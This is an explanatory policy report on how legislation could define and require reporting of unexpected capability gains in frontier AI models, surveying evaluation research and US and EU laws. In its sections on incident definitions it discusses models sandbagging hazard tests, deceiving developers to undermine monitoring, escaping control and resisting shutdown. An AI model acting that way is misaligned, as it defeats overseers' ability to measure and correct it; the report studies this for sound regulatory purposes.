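# How a law can define an unexpected capability gain in an AI model

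## How a released model can gain capabilities, and what a reporting law needs

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on large amounts of text, images or other data that can do many kinds of tasks, from translation to programming. The companies that build the most advanced ones, known as frontier models, test them before release and publish some of the results. These tests are never complete, so a released model may turn out to do things that its developer neither predicted nor found in testing. Some of these capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, matter to public safety. The European Union and California already have rules on reporting serious incidents with such models. A rule on unexpected capability gains is harder to write, because a gain can come long before any harm and because someone has to establish what anyone expected beforehand.

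### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do when a competent user tries to get it to, even if it usually doesn't. A model that writes good Italian on request has that capability even if all its users write to it in English. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and is scored by the number of steps it completes.

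Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. For example, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made earlier language models noticeably better at solving problems. A poor score may therefore reflect weak elicitation rather than a weak model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics test AI, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changes in elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changes of model version did.

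Post-training is any training after the first large run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Inference is the use of a model after training, as when someone asks it for a travel itinerary. Inference compute is the computing power the model uses to answer. A model that works through several possible routes before replying uses more computing power than one that answers at once. Testers usually measure inference compute in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

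### Where the concern began

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) did much to shape the policy concern about unexpected capabilities, which it named the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academics and think-tank researchers.

Anderljung and colleagues observe that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Particular skills can improve abruptly, as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi did in several language models, though researchers dispute how much of that abruptness is real. Developers can't test for every skill, because the tasks at which a general-purpose model might excel are close to unlimited. A model can also gain capabilities after release, as customers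 fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and connect it to tools, and as users find better prompts. These unexpected gains are dangerous because a developer may not know what its safeguards have to guard against, and because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public or stolen. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment, and change the safeguards, whenever significant information about capabilities turned up after release.

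Most of the surprising skills they could point to in 2023 were harmless. They inferred that a dangerous one would arrive the same way, and acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities of the severe kind. The inference has held up fairly well. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards because, even after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This does not prove that the models had that capability. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, makes a similar point about misbehaviour, that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

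### Four routes to a gain

A released model can gain capabilities when its developer updates it. Companies continue fine-tuning models after release to fix faults and add knowledge, and an update aimed at one subject can affect others. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), training that adapted models to medicine also changed about a tenth of their answers to legal questions. Accuracy tests did not detect this because the new answers were, on average, as accurate as the old ones. That change was not a capability gain, but a developer that retests only the subject it meant to change could miss a real gain in another.

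Other people may add tools to a released model or fine-tune it. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on her tools. A language model does better with a calculator and a search engine than without them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures each technique by how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in the first training run to get the same rise in test scores. The typical figure was between 5 and 30 times, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. The one-off cost of adding a technique was below a tenth of the cost of the first run, and often below a thousandth. These figures describe the models of 2023 and may not fit today's, but they show why someone without a large budget could produce a gain.

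Whether an added tool produces a gain in *the model* depends on what counts as part of the model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface. Under this definition, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Fine-tuning that alters the parameters changes the model, while adding a search tool changes only the system. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, over obscene output and placed the fault with the system they had built rather than the underlying model. A reporting duty that covers only gains in "the model" would not cover a case where connecting the model to certain software made it dangerous.

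Someone may also give the same model more inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. They deliberately used simple methods. They raised the token budget to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, had the model summarise its earlier work when a run grew long, and let it submit an answer more than once. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual budget, and newer models usually scored higher than older ones when the budget was large. The exception was medicine, where every model's scores levelled off early.

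AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models on narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In separate tests of simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Because these gains depend more on money than skill, more people will be able to afford them as token prices fall.

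The remaining case is the discovery of an ability the model already had. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that its language model GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript, according to a news report quoted in Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. Legislators have to decide whether such a discovery counts as a gain. If the reporting duty covers only changes to a model, a developer that finds its released model can help design a pathogen has nothing to report, provided the model could always do so. That would be a strange result for a safety law. If the duty also covers discoveries, the reporting deadline can run only from when the developer learns of the ability, and a developer that keeps testing will have more to report than one that stops.

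Extra inference compute reveals an existing ability that the release tests missed if users could always have bought that much, but it lets users do more than before if the developer has just lifted a cap. A law can avoid sorting such cases by defining a capability gain as a rise in what a model can do, or in what people know it can do, relative to a stated earlier point.

### Who falls under the law, and what they must report

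Most AI rules so far use a numerical threshold to determine which developers they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies closer scrutiny above it. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under heightened supervision. For AI, the usual quantity is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶.

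Training compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas evaluation results require a finished model and effects on the public can be observed only after release. It cannot also serve as the reporting trigger, the fact or event that creates the legal duty to report, because a released model's training compute does not change when a user finds a new ability, someone adds a search tool, or the inference budget rises twentyfold. Only further training increases it, and fine-tuning usually adds very little.

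Inference compute makes a training-compute threshold less reliable even as a test of who falls under the law. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match models above it if given enough inference compute, though many techniques of the time soon stopped helping. AISI's network-attack tests have since found no such plateau up to 100 million tokens. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view in the research literature is that training compute remains useful as a pre-screen but cannot be the sole basis for regulation. Bommasani and colleagues likewise favour using it, if at all, as a cheap initial filter.

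For the trigger, Bommasani and colleagues draw on adverse event reporting, which US agencies use to learn of aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. They recommend clear criteria that start narrow, because in other fields loose criteria have buried the useful reports. The analogy holds only partly, because an adverse event is a harm or other bad outcome that has already happened, while a model can become able to sabotage a power grid without having harmed anyone. The trigger for a capability gain therefore has to be a finding about the model, such as a test result. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a hypothetical government-led programme, recommends that reporting rules name the exact capabilities and the evaluations that detect them. It also sets the reporting threshold well below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable, which leaves the authorities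 some time to act.

The case for writing "unexpected" into the law is that a fixed capability level, set at the point of known danger, misses a model that is still below that level but has gained much more capability than anyone planned for.

### What "unexpected" leaves open

A law that uses the term "unexpected capability gain" also needs to specify whose expectations count, which measure applies, which record the result is compared against, and how far the result must exceed expectations.

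Whether a capability gain counts as unexpected can depend on whose expectation the law uses. In 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed its fitted trend for cyber tasks. That was a surprise to anyone forecasting from earlier models, but it may have surprised the two companies less, because they had watched their own models in training. A law could therefore require a report if it used the trend, but not if it used the developer's expectation.

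The measure has to include the test's conditions as well as its name. If the release test allowed 2.5 million tokens and a later one allowed 50 million, AISI's figures imply an apparent sevenfold gain in an unchanged model. That might be worth reporting as a discovery about the model, but a regulator could not distinguish it from the effect of an update without a record of both token budgets.

A reporting law needs a written record of what the developer expected, because a developer can quietly revise an expectation that it never wrote down. Other rules already avoid this problem by referring to a document. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, retraining a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.

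A reporting law also needs a margin, the amount by which a result must exceed the record before a report is due. Scores vary between runs of the same test, so a margin smaller than that variation would trigger reports about noise. Gains also become hard to measure once models can solve a test's hardest questions. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, so AISI could tell that the models had beaten the trend but was very unsure by how much.

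The baseline is the recorded expectation, which could come from three serious candidates. The first is the model's score on tests before release. Using it means assuming that the model can do no more than it did in those tests. The second is the developer's own prediction, written in advance, of how far the score will rise. The third is a trend forecast, which extends the past results of many models to give the range in which the next result should fall.

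The same result can be unexpected by one of the three baselines and expected by another. Suppose a model handles two-hour tasks at release, its developer has predicted no more than four hours within the year, and the industry trend points to six. Ten months later, a test with the same tools and token budget shows it handling five-hour tasks. That gain is unexpected compared with the release tests or the developer's prediction, but not compared with the industry trend.

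## What current laws and bills make developers report

If the five-hour tasks in that example were cyberattacks, no US state law would require the developer to report the gain, because it has not led to harm. One federal bill probably would, but it would require the same report from a developer that had predicted the gain exactly. Lawmakers have so far tied reporting to an incident, to the existence of a dangerous capability, to a change in the model, or to how the model compares with the most advanced ones. One Illinois bill does refer to what the developer foresees, but a lack of foresight would excuse the developer from publishing safety documents.

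### Incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident". The definition, which Counsel Stack, a legal research website, reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
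- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

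Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt, and it could cover a capability hidden by sandbagging, in which a model scores low on a hazard test because it withholds effort. A developer that later found its model had hidden its hacking skill this way might have to report an incident, if a court accepted that the test was part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The clause excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. If the testers simply failed to find the skill, the model deceived nobody, so the later discovery is not an incident.

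New York and Illinois have adopted the same four events almost word for word. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), part of the amended RAISE Act. Illinois's is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois delays several duties until 2028, including the annual outside audit, but its incident-reporting section has no later start date.

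The states differ more on deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident, according to the text on Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police.

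The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour reporting deadline as a key protection that California lacks, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it considerably shorter than California's. The difference hardly matters for capability gains, because neither deadline starts until there is an incident.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, on the State Senate's website, had a broader trigger that required no injury. It covered theft of the weights, unauthorised use, a critical failure of controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would probably still not have covered a new ability that a user deliberately coaxed out of a model, unless the use was unauthorised.

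An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. This would have given regulators a usable record of what each model could do at release. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

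The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws. It counts unauthorised access to the weights, any loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer as incidents. The first two count whether or not anyone is injured, and the bill does not define "loss of control". Under the bill, a developer would have to report a model that escaped its control for an hour and did no damage. Under the state laws, it would have to do so only if the model had also deceived it. Neither the bill nor the state laws would require a developer to report a model that had become able to escape but had not done so.

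| Law or bill | Status | Incidents reportable without injury or damage | Usual deadline | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Deception of the developer | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Deception of the developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Deception of the developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
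| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Deception of the developer, loss of control, unauthorised access to weights | 72 hours | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The New York and Illinois penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under these provisions if it doesn't report. FRONTIER's penalty applies to frontier developers of any size.

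FRONTIER could also displace the state laws. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes FRONTIER as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

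New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. A company that found its model unexpectedly good at hacking while using it internally might well mention this in the summary. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and only internal use, so the company need not report the same ability there if customers find it in the released product.

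### Dangerous capabilities

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is the only one of these measures under which a capability can itself be reportable. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers it covers. A developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. Despite that phrase, the list of activities includes capabilities:

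- **Cyber:** capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software or infrastructure.
- **Weapons:** capabilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by helping people who would otherwise lack the means.
- **AI research:** evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI.

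The cyber and weapons clauses apply only if the scale, speed or sophistication could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The research clause applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious.

None of these clauses refers to what anyone expected. If two companies each release a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, both must report, even if one predicted the ability months earlier and the other learned of it from a customer. This is reasonable because attackers can use a predicted capability as easily as a surprising one. But the government would not learn which developers' predictions had failed. A report must describe the capability, when the developer discovered it, and its known security implications. The bill does not require the developer's earlier forecast or test results, although the Secretary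 could add them.

The bill's coverage rule makes this problem worse. When deciding which models to cover, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model is capable of reportable activity or presents a significant risk of it. Developers would therefore have something to report about many models as soon as the Secretary designated them, and the first reports would largely describe abilities the government already knew about.

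The bill is less clear about what a developer must report after the first report. Suppose a developer reports that its model can carry out two-hour cyberattacks, and a year later finds that it can carry out five-hour ones. The bill requires supplemental reports when "additional material information" about the reported activity becomes available, which might cover the increase. It does not state how large the increase must be, or whether a better score at the same kind of task is material. If neither the two-hour nor the five-hour attacks posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, the developer would not have to report either, even if it had badly misjudged its model.

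The bill does not define "materially", and whether help is material depends on what it is compared with. The weapons clause compares it with what the same people could do without the model. That baseline differs from an expectation, because a developer could test against it without knowing what anyone had predicted, by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine. The cyber clause gives no baseline. A developer might compare its model with unaided hackers, existing hacking software or rival models, and the help from a model no better than its rivals could look material compared with unaided hackers but immaterial compared with those rivals. The Secretary must issue compliance guidelines and make any regulations as unambiguous as practicable, so the government could settle this before the duty took effect.

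It is harder to find a workable reading of "unprompted". A language model produces text in response to an input, so read literally, it never does anything unprompted and the research clause covers nothing. More plausibly, the word means that the model must take up AI research without being asked. But companies automate research by giving models research tasks. A model that designed and ran a month of experiments on an engineer's instructions would fall outside the clause, while one that started a much smaller project on its own might fall within it. Whether the clause applied would then depend on a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The drafters could fix this by deleting the word or, if they meant "without step-by-step human guidance", by writing that instead.

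The bill also excludes some behaviour that appears only in tests, but only under its clause on models that try to evade oversight, deceive people or resist shutdown. Such behaviour is exempt only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act when deployed. The cyber and weapons clauses have no such exclusion, so developers must report a dangerous capability even if it has appeared only in a laboratory test. A law on capabilities needs to cover test results, because testing gives a developer the best chance of finding a dangerous capability before a criminal does. The deception clauses in the state laws and FRONTIER have a broader exclusion, which covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it even if the result is a good guide to how the model would act in use.

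The bill also requires developers to report near misses, where harm was reasonably likely and only luck or someone else's conduct prevented it. It gives the example of a user who lacked the ability or intent to cause the harm. A developer could therefore have to report that its model gave an incompetent criminal a workable plan to attack a power station, and it might first learn of the capability from that incident.

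A catch-all clause would let the Secretary add, by rulemaking, any other capability, incident or combination of circumstances relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. If the bill passes, this is probably the easiest way to create a federal duty to report unexpected gains. The Secretary could require developers to report when a model exceeds their recorded prediction on a named cyber test by a stated amount. The Secretary would have to show a connection to serious harm, so the rule could not cover surprising gains in, say, poetry translation. Until the Secretary made such a rule, developers would have no duty to report a gain merely because it was unexpected.

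Violations carry a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence. The bill also bars anyone from using a report as evidence in court against the developer that filed it. Governments may not use the information in the report to regulate that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to a risk. These protections weaken the incentive to stop testing but do not remove it, because a plaintiff can still rely on evidence obtained independently.

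### What the developer foresees

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, refers directly to a developer's expectations. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers from liability for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in certain kinds of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the results of its risk assessments.

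SB 3444 waives its publication conditions if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm between the new model and one it has already evaluated. The bill imposes no duty to report an incident or a discovery, so the waiver removes only a condition of legal protection.

The effect is nearly the opposite of what a law on unexpected gains needs, because the models that surprise their developers are the most likely to have been released without a published assessment. A developer might reasonably believe that its new model is much like the last one, skip the protocol and the report, and find after release that the new model is far better at designing pathogens. The developer would keep its protection, because the bill bases protection on what the developer could reasonably foresee, not on what happened.

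The word "reasonably" limits the abuse, because a developer that trained its new model with ten times as much computing power would struggle to argue that it foresaw no material difference. But the bill doesn't require the developer to write down what it foresaw or why. After a disaster, a court would have to reconstruct the developer's expectations from whatever emails and test results had survived.

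The bill's choice of comparison is better. The developer must compare a new model with an earlier one that it has evaluated in a manner substantially similar to the bill's requirements. If a developer releases a second model without an evaluation because it resembles the first, the developer must compare a third model with the first, not the second. This prevents a developer from moving far from its last tested model through a series of small, untested changes. A reporting law could use the same comparison but require a report when the developer finds a material difference that it had not foreseen.

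### Changes to the model

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

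This definition would handle some gains well. A developer that connected a released model to software for scanning networks would be adding a feature, and might have to publish a new assessment before or at launch. Anyone can check whether a developer has added a feature, without asking what the company expected. But the definition would not cover a customer's discovery that a model can already carry out five-hour attacks, because the developer has changed nothing. It also does not clearly cover further training that makes a model more capable while customers keep using it through the same website. However, the bill's rule for counting training compute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that the drafters considered retraining a substantial modification.

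The definition is also partly circular. A change is substantial if it makes a risk assessment necessary, but a developer may need to assess the risk to find out whether the change was substantial. FRONTIER would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue criteria within 180 days of enactment. New York and Illinois both require a report for a "substantially modified" model. They leave more to the companies, asking each large developer to describe in its own safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough.

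### The most advanced models as the comparison

The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold has these capabilities. Under Article 51, a model that has them is classified as having systemic risk, which gives the company extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

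Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

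This is a comparison with other models, so it can produce odd results in a law about unexpected gains. A company must notify the Commission if its model matches the best in the world, even if the model is exactly as good as the company intended. It doesn't have to do so for a small model that turns out to be several times better at hacking than predicted, as long as that model remains well behind the leaders. The standard also rises as other models improve, so a score that put a model among the most advanced in January may be ordinary by December.

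Article 52 could still cover one kind of unexpected gain, in which a model below the compute threshold reaches the level of the leading models when users give it a very large inference budget. The compute presumption would not apply, but the model would arguably have high-impact capabilities, and the provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission. If the provider has already notified the Commission about a model, Article 52 does not require a second notification when someone discovers a further ability. Any update would have to come through other duties, such as those attached to the Model Reports that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice submit. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so outsiders' discoveries can have legal consequences even if the provider reports nothing.

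### Whether surprise is ever the trigger

No enacted law considered here requires developers to report something just because it is unexpected. New York's RAISE Act comes closest in its stated purpose. Its legislative findings state that incident reporting lets the government monitor effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But findings only explain why a legislature acted. The duty to report depends on the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which does not mention emerging capabilities.

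That definition may even exclude the most surprising cases, because in all three states a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable", and the clause on harm covers only harm that results from such a risk. If a model caused a disaster through an ability that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, its developer could argue that the harm did not result from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A court might well reject this argument by defining the risk broadly, since everyone can foresee that a frontier model might assist a cyberattack, even if nobody foresaw the particular method. Still, the wording shows that the drafters were thinking about known dangers.

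New York and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model. At release, a developer might publish a finding that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, then learn six months later that it could. The original statement is lawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Repeating it after the discovery would probably break the law, but the rule does not expressly require the developer to correct it or tell the state about the discovery.

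FRONTIER comes much closer to requiring reports of unexpected capability gains, although the duty falls on an outside verifier. The bill would require each very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier must report at least every six months. It must also send a supplemental report to the government and the developer within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid in light of "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes". The same applies if it determines that the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate, or that something the developer told the government in response to an earlier assessment is no longer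 accurate.

The bill does not define "emergent", which researchers sometimes use for skills that appear abruptly as models grow and sometimes for any skill that nobody designed. Which meaning applies matters little, because a verifier that learns of a capability by any route can rely on "new information" instead. Unlike the incident laws, the clause also provides a dated written finding to compare the new evidence with.

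That finding, however, is about whether the safeguards are adequate, and under the bill they are if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could become twice as good at cyberattacks as its developer predicted without triggering a supplemental report, if the verifier judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk and that everything the developer had told the government remained accurate. A report also depends on the verifier finding out about the gain. The developer must give the verifier records and access to systems on request, but the supplemental-report clause does not require the developer to volunteer a surprising test result between assessments.

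## Choosing the measure and the size of gain that counts

The FRONTIER Act's supplemental-report clause mentions "emergent model capabilities" but gives no way to measure one. A law could use a calculation instead. A developer would owe a report when

*O* − *E* > *M* and *S* ≥ *F*

Here *O* is the observed result on a named test, *E* is the result expected under the baseline, and *M* is the margin. *S* measures how serious the capability is, and *F* is the floor, the lowest seriousness the law covers. *S* can be the same score as *O* or a separate measurement, such as how much the model helps a novice.

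In the earlier example, the model's result exceeded its developer's prediction by one hour. The developer would have to report this if the margin were half an hour, but not if it were two hours. A law that fixed the baseline but let each company choose the margin would therefore let the company decide whether to report.

The floor excludes surprises that don't matter to public safety. The margin excludes dangerous capabilities that the baseline predicted correctly, so those capabilities need a separate duty like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

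### Why "emergent" does not supply a test

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. Most researchers who use the word follow this definition. Scores stay near random guessing and then rise steeply once models pass a certain size. In one example from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

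This definition compares models of different sizes, but a law on released models mostly has to compare one model with itself at two dates. A user might, for example, find a prompt that makes a released model much better at hacking without any change in the model's size. The size at which an ability appears can also vary. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can produce the same ability in a smaller model.

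In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the sharp jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For a 20-step cyberattack, this gives:

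| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |

As the model's reliability at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises about thirtyfold. Someone who saw only the completion rate might think the model had suddenly learned to hack. The average number of steps the model completes triples over the same range and reveals the change earlier.

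Small tests make a gain look more sudden than it is. A model with a 1.2% chance of completing the attack has a 56% chance of failing all of 50 attempts, so its developer could easily record the ability as absent. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. When they generated more test data, even the smaller models did better than chance at arithmetic, and when they gave credit for partly correct answers, scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

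Wei and colleagues had already accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that it explained everything, and later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Those results led to a rival definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), under which an ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

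Luck also affects whether a model gains a capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset part of a small language model at random and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of data. With one mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored 25% or more. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the chance of landing in the better cluster rose gradually, although any single series of models could show a sudden jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at different times in training, and that some of the smallest never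 did.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and nobody trains a frontier model 80 times to measure how much the result varies. But the experiments suggest that a developer could predict carefully from a smaller model and still be wrong by chance. A reporting duty should therefore not imply fault by the developer. Companies that expect blame will also be slower to report.

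Scientists have not settled how far reported emergence depends on the choice of metric. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard, under which researchers should identify a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. Without one, they write, "emergence" amounts to the observer's surprise.

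A law on unexpected gains is concerned with whether anyone predicted a gain, so legislators don't need to settle the dispute over emergence. A developer can correctly predict an abrupt gain and still underestimate a smooth one. Using the word "emergent" in the law would only invite litigation over which definition applied.

Legislators need to specify how testers score each test, because the scoring method can determine whether a developer must report a gain. With a margin of 10 percentage points on the completion rate, a developer would not have to report an improvement in a model's reliability at each step from 80% to 85%, or from 85% to 90%. A rise from 90% to 95% would add 24 points to the completion rate and require a report. A margin of one step on the average number of steps completed would require a report in all three cases.

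Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724. Counting wrong symbols makes this look like a small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. A model that completes 19 steps of an attack but can never complete the last one may also pose little danger. A sensible rule would therefore require both a partial score, as an early warning, and a completion rate, to judge how serious the capability is. AISI already produces a partial score by counting the steps completed in its 32-step network attack.

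### How large a margin has to be

A score from a limited number of tasks is an estimate of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Its standard error is the typical distance between the two. For pass-or-fail tasks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

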